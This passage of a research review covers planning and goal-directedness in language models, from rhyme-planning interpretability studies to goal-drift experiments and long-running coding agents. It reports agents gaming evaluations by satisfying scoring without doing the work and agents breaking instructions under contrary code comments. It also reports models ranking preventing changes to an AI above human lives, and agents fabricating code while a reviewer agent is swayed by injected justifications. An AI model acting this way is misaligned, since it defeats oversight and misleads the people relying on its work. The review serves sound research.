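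The larger models sometimes planned for short phrases. For example, a feature for "night" could become active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen used such features to steer models that were continuing simple children's stories, and the larger models more often adapted the preceding words to fit the target word. But few outputs made sense, contained the target word and had earlier words that fit it, and such features occurred in only a small minority of couplets.

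Training may explain why backward planning develops so late. A base model learns from fixed text, so if it wrongly predicts "a" where the document has "an", it still predicts the next word from "an", and its mistake doesn't carry forward. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage planning more, because the model has to continue from its own words, but they didn't test this.

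### What happens at the line break

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared probing and patching in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion weights. They first tested how far ahead probes could predict tokens in ordinary text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline that used only how common each token was.

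In couplets, the rhyme word came an average of eight tokens after the line break, but probes at the line break predicted it far better than that distance would suggest. In the largest model of each family, the line-break probes also did better than probes at the first token of the second line, which is closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest, on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy. The line break is clearly special, but these results alone don't establish that the models plan there.

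Patching gave a different result. Ma and Rui used pairs of first lines, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear", and counted how often the second line switched to the other rhyme.

| Model | After patching the first line's last word | After patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

These figures come from patching every layer at once. In Gemma-3-27B, patching only layer 33 at the line break switched the rhyme in 63% of samples. Patching the last word worked in this model's early layers but became much less effective around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. The network seems to move the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. In the other models, the information at the line break has almost no effect on the rhyme, although a probe can read it.

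Ma and Rui traced the move to attention heads in Gemma-3-27B. No single head had a measurable effect, but patching the five heads that attended most strongly from the line break to the last word switched the rhyme in 46% of samples. In a stricter test, they changed the activations at the last word and let the change reach the line break only through these heads. The rhyme then switched in 57% of samples, which is 90% of the effect of patching the whole layer. Random sets of heads had no effect.

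The 63% figure comes from 20 samples for each of five pairs of lines, and the rate varied from 40% to 90% between pairs. Ma and Rui also repeated the experiment with steering vectors on a larger set of poems and found the same difference between the three models, which makes that difference convincing despite the doubt about the exact percentage. But they counted rhymes and did not test whether the words in the middle of the line led up to them. The five heads might just copy a sound to a convenient place, which would involve much less planning than choosing "rabbit" and building a sentence around it.

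In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for Lindsey and colleagues' effect in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Steering at the line break had a strong effect, but on the wrong word. In one Gemma model, injecting "around" made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the original poem's rhyme.

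Jacopin selected the features in that experiment by the words they promote, so they could have been the wrong ones. Jacopin also ran a test on Gemma 2 2B that doesn't require choosing features. It patched the line break, replacing all the activations there with those from a poem that differed only in the last word of the third line. The fourth line's rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be chance. Jacopin concludes that the rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku may not extend to models this small, and does not claim to have refuted the original result.

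### Why the studies disagree about how common planning is

Ma and Rui found a causal role for the line break in one of 14 models, but Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" in *What's the Plan?*. They studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They made a steering vector by averaging the activations on lines that rhyme with, for instance, "pain", subtracting the average on lines that rhyme with "sick", and multiplying the difference by 1.5. Adding this vector at a single token changed the rhyme in every model.

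The two studies agree more than these summaries suggest. Most of the steering in Maar and colleagues' study worked at the last word of the first line, where Ma and Rui's patching also worked. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, and Gemma3 27B is the model Ma and Rui singled out. The studies differ mainly on whether an effect at the last word counts as planning.

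Changing the activations at "fright" so that they resemble those for "fear" probably shouldn't count as evidence of planning on its own. The change is much like editing the poem, and a model that improvises, looking back at the first line only when it needs a rhyme, would also switch to the new rhyme. An effect at the line break is stronger evidence of planning because the line break has no sound of its own, so the network must have put the information about the rhyme there.

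Maar and colleagues have better evidence than this, because they also tested the words before the rhyme. They took a finished second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the first line and the last word, and had the model supply a new last word. With no first line to rhyme with, the model should choose an "-ick" word more often than chance only if the rest of the second line leads to one. All the models returned to the original rhyme sound more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to theirs.

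This is hard to reconcile with Hanna and Ameisen's negative result, but the two tests differ. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and looked for any tendency towards the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, steered the model in both cases, and checked whether the steered wording gave an additional advantage. The first test could therefore detect a weak preparation for the rhyme that the second would miss. Even so, the regeneration results suggest that some backward planning in couplets is more common than Hanna and Ameisen's experiment indicates.

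The experiments on "a" and "an" differ in a similar way. Maar and colleagues steered models at the question mark ending a question, for instance from the answer "an eye" towards "a heart". All 23 models shifted from "an" to "a" before they wrote the noun, whereas the smallest Qwen-3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's task never chose "an". But Maar and colleagues' steering vector contains every average difference between the two sets of questions. If the activations at the question mark already favour one article, the vector may change the article directly rather than through the noun. Steering with an average difference does not rule out this kind of shortcut, which Hanna and Ameisen's test was meant to exclude by holding the other features fixed.

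In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) set a stricter test and applied it to Gemma-2-2B. A feature counts as planning only if it promotes a later token and if suppressing the feature removes that token from the output and changes both the next token and at least one token in between. If a feature has an effect only immediately before the later token, the model is improvising. Given the carrot line, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed the test, and the features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word.

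On 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve, Nainani and colleagues found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. They gave the other 36 neither label. In one of the planning cases, the program had to arrange digits into the largest possible number. The model began by writing "digits", and features for "sort" were already active. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model began with a different variable, never sorted the digits, and failed the task. The same model can therefore plan in code and improvise in a poem, so a result from couplets may not be much evidence of how a coding agent works.

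| Study | Models (weights) | Evidence it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features at the line break change both the rhyme and the words before it | Found, in some poems |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen-3 models (0.6 to 14 billion) | Both conditions, tested separately | Found over a few tokens; little backward planning in couplets |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models (0.6 to 70 billion) | Patching the line break changes the rhyme | Found in Gemma-3-27B only |
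| Maar and colleagues | 23 models (1 to 32 billion) | Steering one token changes the ending and the words before it | Found in all |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | One feature promotes a later token and shapes the path to it | Found in 13 of 60 coding tasks, but not in the couplet |
| Jacopin | Four models (0.6 to 2.6 billion) | Steering or patching the line break changes the rhyme | Not found |

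Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of planning, and some of the rest comes from model size. Larger models do better on nearly every measure of planning, but size doesn't explain everything. Llama-3.1-70B showed almost no effect at the line break, while the much smaller Gemma2 9B did show one. Something in the design or training of the Gemma models may lead them to use that position, but nobody has identified what.

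The measured effect of steering also depends on the method. Jacopin points out that Lindsey and colleagues did not report how strongly they steered, and that the best strength varied 25-fold across the small models. In one case, injecting a different feature changed the increase in the target word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. Even the larger increase brought that probability to less than 1%, so the word would almost never have appeared in the text. The steering vectors of Maar and colleagues also differ in size, by a factor of more than ten between some models, so the same multiplier can steer some networks much more strongly than others.

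Post-training seems to strengthen planning that the base model already does. Maar and colleagues found higher scores in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions. The base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 tasks on which the tuned version improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned version planned. In some failures, the base model planned for the wrong token. For one formula, it had features for both the correct "2" and a mistaken minus sign, and it gave the right answer when the minus-sign features were suppressed.

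### From a planned word to a lasting goal

Most of these experiments use open models that are small by late 2026 standards. The Opus 4.6 result extends one rhyme experiment to a much stronger model, but doesn't show how far ahead that model can plan. The tasks also test planning over only the next few words or, at most, a line of verse or a few lines of code, and a plan to write "rabbit" is complete once the model writes the word.

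An agent repairing the shop's discount function would need a plan that lasts across several model calls. The model keeps nothing between calls, so a latent plan would have to form again each time from the transcript and the weights. This is quite possible, since the same text tends to produce the same activations, but none of these studies tested it. They also did not test whether a model keeps a plan when a tool returns an unexpected result.

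Some evidence suggests that larger networks hold more in their activations than the next word. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) calculates a direction in the activations for each word in the vocabulary. Averaged over many texts, this direction makes the model more likely to write the word now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the directions for "halfway" and "done" appeared in its activations, though neither word was in the request or the reply. When this part of the activations was suppressed, the model could still write fluently but struggled with complex reasoning.

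The same method found "secretly" and "trick" in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code. This comes closer to an internal goal, but the researchers had trained that behaviour deliberately. Also, a word that is active on one text does not necessarily direct behaviour on others. A stronger test would start with an agent not trained to have a particular aim. Researchers would look for a representation of making checks pass, suppress it in many unrelated tasks, and see whether the agent stopped tampering with tests but could still repair code as well as before.

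## Testing whether agents have goals of their own

An agent that completes the shop's repair has shown that it can do the repair, but not that it has a goal. An agent that fails may lack the ability, or may have it and not use it. Measures of goal-directedness are meant to separate an agent's ability from its use of that ability. Even a perfect measure would leave the harder problem of telling whether the goal is the agent's own, because somebody may have typed it into the agent's context.

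### Measuring effort separately from ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available abilities for a given goal. Their score is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the agent's abilities − random result)

In one task, a model is given three to five simulated blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but a typical measurement is off by about 10%. In a separate test, the same model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers use its errors in that test to simulate the tower it would build if it measured just as carefully during the larger task.

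Suppose random pairs of blocks make towers of 15 cm on average. One model could reach 18 cm with careful measuring but reaches only 17, so it scores (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or 0.67. A second model is worse at estimating heights and could reach only 16.5 cm. If it reaches 16.5, it scores 1, even though its tower is lower.

Most of the models, all from early 2025 or before, scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before going ahead. Adding "really go for it" to the system prompt improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's towers, but they still fell well short of what it was able to build.

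The models ranked in much the same order on all four main tasks, so something in the weights seems to affect how thoroughly a model works on whatever it is asked to do. But a low score may not mean a weak goal. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep outputs short, which would compete with careful measuring. Their tests also cover only the goal given in the prompt.

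MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask instead how well a supposed goal predicts behaviour. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. They assume that the mouse wants the cheese but makes mistakes, choose the error rate that fits best, and compare the resulting predictions with a coin toss:

score = average log p(action, given the goal) − average log p(action, if random)

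If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives the cheese's side a probability of 0.8. The first term is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, and the second is log 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

The same calculation works for an agent that takes its goal from its instructions. Suppose an agent is told "left" or "right" equally often and always obeys. A preference for the left predicts its moves no better than a coin toss and scores 0, while a preference for going wherever it is told scores 0.69. If the agent obeyed "left" every time but "right" only half the time, it would go left 75% of the time, and the preference for the left would score 0.13. If an agent has a goal of its own, a preference for that goal should score above 0 across many different instructions.

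The score depends heavily on which goals the researcher considers. Any fixed behaviour fits the goal of behaving in exactly that way, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model against the text it outputs. Reaching an easy goal is also weak evidence that an agent was pursuing it. In their grid experiment, an agent that always acted optimally scored lower as the target area grew, because more ways of moving would have reached it. Passing the shop's discount test is similarly weak evidence, because most sensible edits to the faulty line would pass.

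### A goal square and a useless key

Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with probes, the small classifiers that read information from activations. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, a text map of a grid and had it move one square at a time towards a marked goal. The grids measured 7 to 15 squares on each side and ranged from open floors to mazes. The researchers compared each move with those on a shortest route.

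The agent made an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It made no mistakes on open grids, but in the densest mazes only 66.6% of its moves were optimal. Rotating the grid, reflecting it, flipping it along the diagonal or swapping the start with the goal made no significant difference, though these changes would have affected the results of an agent that habitually drifted towards one corner.

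When a locked door blocked the route, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the key was useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. That figure understates the key's effect, because 75% of the agent's wasted moves in those grids went towards the key. On another map, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same map without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. Someone could test this by changing the "K" on the map to another letter and describing the object as a pebble.

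Before the model wrote any reasoning, a probe could identify the contents of about 70 to 75% of the squares. Even on the largest grids, the recovered map placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average. Errors in the map may explain some of the agent's mistakes, since an agent that places the goal one column too far left will turn too early. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the recovered map. Some of these would be right by chance, because there are only four directions and often two of them are good.

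A second probe predicted the agent's upcoming moves. It identified the next move 41.5% of the time before the written reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Predictions of the first five moves together were more accurate before the reasoning than after it. Before the reasoning, the probe got all five right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Accuracy in recovering the map also fell, from 75% before the reasoning to 60% afterwards. The network seems to represent the rough layout of the area and the route at first, then mainly the next move.

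It is less clear whether the agent uses the information the probes found. Replacing activations in one layer at the tokens where the probes worked did not change the agent's moves. Replacing them in all layers at once changed the moves, but only when done at the tokens of the map or just before the move.

All of this is good evidence that the agent pursues the goal square, but the prompt told it to. When the researchers moved the goal, the agent went to the new square, as it would if it were just heading for whatever square the prompt named. If the model had a goal of its own, it would still pursue that goal when told to go somewhere else, but the researchers didn't test this. The attraction to the key is the only behaviour in the study that the prompt did not call for, and an association between words could produce it.

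### Changing the goal during a run

Studies of goal drift come closer, because they put the agent under pressure to abandon its stated goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt might tell the agent to minimise the emissions of the companies in the fund, while the agent received emails and news items with arguments for higher profits. The drift score compares how the agent invests with and without this pressure. If the agent puts 80% of the available money into shares that fit the goal without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

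When the goal was stated plainly, agents told to maximise profit drifted more (scores of 0.51 to 0.93) than agents told to minimise emissions (0.25 to 0.37). Training may have given the models a leaning towards the environment, or the environmental emails may have been more persuasive. A system prompt that called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift in both groups.

In a harder version, the agent first had to seek profit as a temporary means and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong shares in 240 runs, whereas GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters. Arike and colleagues tested three explanations:

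- The instruction might lose influence as it gets further away. They replaced the profit phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, and most agents drifted much less.
- The agent might copy its own earlier behaviour. They replaced its replies in the profit phase with meaningless strings, and the more of these the context contained, the more the agents failed to return to their task.
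- Some models might be better at reminding themselves of the original goal. The researchers had GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet continue each other's transcripts. GPT-4o mini then drifted less and Sonnet more, though most of these changes were not statistically significant and a large gap between the models remained.

The test with meaningless strings suggests that agents drift mainly because they continue the pattern in the transcript. Most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant, so Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

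In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 quarters. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted its behaviour, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the stated goal. The models that adopted the drift had resisted the same pressure when they started from a clean transcript, so the inherited transcript must have caused them to drift. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered much better after such a handover.

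Menon and colleagues also changed the goal itself. After an agent had sought profit for 15 quarters, they edited the original system prompt to ask for lower emissions, left the rest of the transcript alone and ran ten more quarters. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to seeking lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept seeking profit, though Sonnet with extended reasoning usually switched.

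Sonnet probably kept seeking profit in the reversal test because it was continuing a transcript that still contained 15 quarters of profit-seeking. Another test makes a built-in preference for profit unlikely. When the system prompt asked for profit and the next user message asked for lower emissions, Sonnet without extended reasoning usually followed the user. Continuing to pursue a goal after the request changes is therefore evidence of an internal goal only if the researcher changes the transcript too.

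Coding agents provide better evidence that training matters. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents in OpenCode an instruction that favoured one value and added code comments that favoured the opposite value. Each run had 12 small programming tasks. In one setting, the instruction was to pass on user records without anonymising them, and the comments warned about privacy law. GPT-5 mini broke the instruction almost every time when the comments were present, but never when they were absent. When the researchers reversed the setup, so that the instruction was to anonymise the records and the comments opposed it, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always followed the instruction.

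Agents also became more likely to break the instruction as a run went on. When the instruction favoured speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini broke the instruction in every run by the ninth task.

A warning about legal penalties may be a stronger argument than a complaint about lost accuracy, so the asymmetry alone doesn't establish a trained preference. The comparison between models is more convincing, because Grok Code Fast 1 received the same instructions and comments but leaned the other way on privacy, and openly described to the user how it exported records without anonymising them. Since the text was the same, the difference most likely came from the weights. Even so, these leanings mostly appeared only when something in the context triggered them. Haiku rarely broke an instruction unless the comments gave it a reason.

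### Stable choices between outcomes

Another approach gives the model no task to pursue and asks what it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, took 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented these in pairs to 23 models, which had to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a spread σ:

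p(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ turns the gap between the two utilities into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1 and y of 0, and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose x about 92% of the time.

Coherent preferences should rarely form cycles, in which x is preferred to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they get larger, and that these include troubling values, such as placing an AI's existence above human well-being.

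Coherent preferences are weaker evidence that a model has goals than they seem. Most people would rather receive money than owe it, and prevent a war than receive a pet. A model that had learned these common rankings from text could answer consistently without wanting any of the outcomes.

Two studies from June 2026 repeated the method and then tested how far the preferences extend. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on choices between 50 outcomes, putting the choices inside different writing tasks, such as a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The overall ranking stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks.

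The ratios between the utilities of different outcomes were less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio was 2.47 times as large in one writing task as in another. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death there when it wrote a school essay. It did so for two regions when it wrote a video script, and for none in the other three tasks.

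The wording of the question mattered less than the writing task. In a related test of preferences between countries, paraphrasing changed one Llama model's choices significantly in 10% of comparisons, while changing the task did so in 37%. Trhlik and colleagues could not tell whether the model's preferences changed or whether it was inferring what that kind of text would normally contain. If it was inferring, some of the values come from the kind of document being written. The stable part of the ranking could still reflect a trained disposition.

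In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first confirmed that seven models had coherent preferences, which predicted 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had set aside for testing. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If the text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged pairs of texts without knowing which outcome each text would fund.

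| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, not a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Added instruction to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, not "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, not an unspecified one | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. The models were capable of better work, because telling them to make an effort improved it. Some consequences did affect them, since harmful ones made their work worse.

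This is strong evidence against reading the choices as desires that drive behaviour in general, but it doesn't rule out an effect on other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals, though the effects on task performance were mixed. They also didn't test the most capable models. The drop in quality for harmful causes looks like a tendency learned in post-training, since the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid.

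### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Some of the difficulty would remain even with unlimited data. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves bounds on how much an observer can infer about an agent in new situations. An agent's behaviour depends on its beliefs as well as its goals, and its beliefs may be wrong. The proofs use models of the world that fit everything observed so far but differ in cases the observer hasn't seen.

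For example, watching an agent make a thousand repairs with locked test files can't show whether it aims to write correct programs or just to pass the tests, but watching it make one repair with an editable test file might. The bounds are therefore a better argument against passive observation than against experiments. Arghal and colleagues cite a result that a researcher who can design the agent's environments can in principle identify its goal, but only under strong assumptions that language models don't meet, such as that the agent always acts optimally.

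Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or internal states. One of their concerns is that goals can be coarse or underspecified. In the shop, "make this test pass", "charge customers correctly" and "do what the developer wants" all describe the same repair, so a researcher has to choose which to test. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

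A score has meaning only in relation to the goals the researcher considered. But researchers can still compare two goals by finding a case where the goals lead to different actions. They don't need a complete list of an agent's goals to find out whether it will change a test to make it pass.

### Separating borrowed goals from trained ones

The drift that models inherit from another model's transcript is the clearest case of behaviour that comes from the context, and the walk to the goal square fits the same explanation. GPT-5 mini and Grok lean in opposite directions on privacy, which suggests that some dispositions are in the weights. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues also suggests this, since copies of o3 with different beliefs about the grader behaved differently on the same request. The o3 result is stronger evidence for a goal than the privacy result, because the model changed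 its behaviour according to what it believed would earn reward.

A trained disposition may be only a habit, so it matters whether an agent's behaviour responds to the value of its outcome. Everitt and colleagues note that psychologists use this test to distinguish habits from goal-directed behaviour. A rat with a habit of pressing a lever may keep pressing when it no longer wants the food, while a rat that presses to get the food should stop.

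A similar experiment with coding agents could start from two copies of one model. Researchers would train both with reinforcement learning, rewarding the first copy whenever visible tests pass and the second only when the program is correct. They would check that both copies can repair code equally well, then put them in the same harness with the same tools. They would vary the request and the transcript independently, sometimes giving one copy a transcript from the other. In some jobs, they would tell the agent that a hidden check decides whether the work passes, so editing the visible tests would achieve nothing.

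| Change | If the context supplies the goal | If training left a habit of editing tests | If training left a goal of passing checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New request and transcript, same copy | The agent follows the new text | It still edits tests | It still looks for ways to pass |
| Same request and transcript, other copy | Little changes | Test-editing changes | The pursuit of passing changes |
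| Hidden check replaces the visible test | The agent follows the request | It edits the visible test anyway | It leaves the visible test alone and looks for a way past the hidden check |

The last row is the most informative, because only an agent with the goal of passing checks has a reason to change its method in that way. The jobs would need several kinds of hidden check, including some unlike anything in training, because a model could also have learned a separate habit for each familiar kind. The results will probably be mixed, with the request determining most of what the agent does and training determining what it does when the request is vague or hard to satisfy.

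## What agents do in real use and on long tasks

Experiments on an agent's goals usually last a few hours, in settings that researchers built for the purpose. Outside such experiments, people have left agents running on one project for weeks or months. The records of these projects show how long agents can keep working and how much help they get.

### Auto-GPT in 2023

Auto-GPT gave many people their first chance to watch a language model run with little supervision. Users set its goal, which could be as ordinary as planning a dinner party. One user told it to destroy humanity and named the result ChaosGPT. It reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and posted contemptuous tweets about people.

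The blog Thought Eddies has a log of an agent planning a dinner party. The user named the agent Chef-GPT and asked for three appetisers, two main courses, two desserts and a grocery list. The agent searched the web for recipes and began to work through an article. Another run, on a different kind of task, reached the command `do_nothing`, one of the commands the harness accepted. A reviewer at Tom's Hardware, who tried Auto-GPT and a similar program called BabyAGI in April 2023, couldn't find "a single practical use case where they do a good job".

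Many runs got stuck repeating one subtask. Developers blamed the program's poor memory, a fault in the harness rather than the model. That explanation is plausible, since a model will probably repeat a web search if the record of it has dropped out of the context.

Other failures came more from the model. Agents of that period often continued as if an action had worked, even when the result in their context showed that it had failed. The mistaken report of success then became part of the context for the next call. Separating the model's effect from the program's would require running a 2026 model in the 2023 program and the 2023 model in a current harness.

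### Whether errors compound

Auto-GPT's failures seemed to confirm a general argument that agents are likely to fail at long tasks because each step is another chance to make a mistake. If one mistake ruins the task and the steps are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

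The usual reply is that agents see the results of their actions and can correct themselves. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and repairs a share c of its mistakes, it completes n steps with probability

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ

An agent that repairs nine in ten mistakes completes the 100 steps about 90% of the time, but its success rate falls back to 37% at 1,000 steps. Correcting a fixed share of mistakes therefore only postpones the problem, in this case until jobs are ten times as long. Mistakes may also make further mistakes more likely, as when an agent continues a transcript that has already drifted from its goal.

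Data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, can help test the argument. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs each agent six times on every task, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is 50%. The horizon measures a task's difficulty rather than how long the agent runs, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

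GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The compounding argument gives nearly the same figure if we assume that each step stands for two minutes of human work and succeeds 99% of the time. The chance of finishing then falls to one half after 69 steps, or 2 hours and 18 minutes.

However, the argument predicts the wrong pattern of failures. For tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it predicts success rates of about 63% down to 40%, so all six runs should have the same outcome on only 3% to 7% of the tasks. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks and always failed on another third.

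Most of GPT-5's failures at this length therefore came from tasks it failed every time, rather than from random mistakes at individual steps. Perhaps those tasks needed a skill it lacked. This pattern would appear if an agent corrected its random mistakes, since it can't correct a lack of ability in the same way, or if it rarely made such mistakes.

Horizons have since grown so long that METR has trouble measuring them. In January 2026, METR (2026) noted that even its enlarged set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. In May it added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In the example with two-minute steps, a 16-hour horizon requires an error rate of about 0.14% per step, a seventh of the rate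 that fits GPT-5. Models have improved again since May.

Cheating makes the measurements even harder to interpret. Metavert lists three figures that METR calculated for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of them robust. The highest figure does not necessarily show that the agent persists at long projects, because in many runs it satisfied the scoring software without doing the work. Either a goal of passing checks or a learned habit of taking shortcuts could produce this behavior.

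METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with complete instructions, and software can score the result. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

### Rebuilding a video game

Some real projects are almost as tidy as METR's tasks. One example is reconstructing the source code of video games from the finished programs. In October 2026 decomp.dev, a website for hobbyists who do this, announced that it was closing. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that AI had made trivially easy the work that used to take groups of volunteers years. The site's administrator still listed "the right guidance, human input, and code reviews" among the conditions for good results.

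The strictest version of this work requires the new source code to compile into exactly the same bytes as the original game. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that this suits agents because software can compare the two files and return a pass or a fail, so an agent can keep trying for hours without a person grading each attempt. In many of the recent successes, AI finished the remaining work after volunteers had spent five or six years on the project.

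In *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, Heumann (2026) describes spending three months running agents on a first-person shooter. In the first month, three agents reconstructed the code and a fourth reviewed it. They got through about 80% of the game, and it could start, show its menu and load maps. The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some of the game's logic and removed parts they judged unnecessary. They had also replaced simple variables with hash tables (a more elaborate way of storing data), which were far slower to access.

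The reviewer accepted many of these changes because the other agents had written comments justifying them. Heumann compares this to an accidental prompt injection, in which text the model should only examine influences its behaviour. The deeper problem was that nobody had defined what counted as correct. The team had also asked for a modernised game, so the reviewer couldn't easily tell a mistake from an improvement. The team paused modernisation and began building an automatic check to compare each function with the original. *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, from Tom's Hardware, identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* and reports that 83% of the functions matched byte for byte by October.

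The agents also lost focus. They started new functions before finishing old ones, waited idly while automated tests ran, and closed tasks without checking that the work was complete. The team wrote a document setting out the goal and the working rules, and a timer prompted the agents to reread it every hour. This worked well until the end of the project. Much of the agents' apparent persistence therefore came from the document and the hourly reminders.

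| What the agents did | What probably produced it | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Worked towards one result for three months | The goal document and the hourly reminder | People wrote the document; the harness inserted the reminder |
| Found the next unfinished piece of work | A list with one entry per source file | People designed it; the agents kept it up to date |
| Responded when a change broke the program | Automatic failure messages in a shared chat channel | The environment |
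| Reconstructed the functions in readable C++ | Skill at reading and writing code | The model |
| Turned simple variables into hash tables, though nobody had asked | Habits learned from other software | The model |

Heumann mostly used Claude Sonnet 5 but also ran Claude Opus 5.5 and three other models. Because no single model was used throughout, the documents and the task list preserved the project's purpose from beginning to end. The models may still have shared dispositions, such as a tendency to keep going until a task looks finished.

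Three months of work also isn't a three-month task in METR's sense. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The parts of a game are less independent than that, because functions share data and call one another, but an agent can rebuild one function without knowing much about what other agents did earlier. Dividing the work this way limits the damage from compounding errors, because a mistake in one function usually affects only that function, which can be redone if it fails the check.

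The team tried other harnesses and found that the choice "barely mattered". It kept its task list, reminders and chat channel outside the coding harness, so changing the harness probably left much of the support for long tasks in place. This may explain why the finding seems to contradict the controlled studies of harnesses.

### Writing code at Google DeepMind

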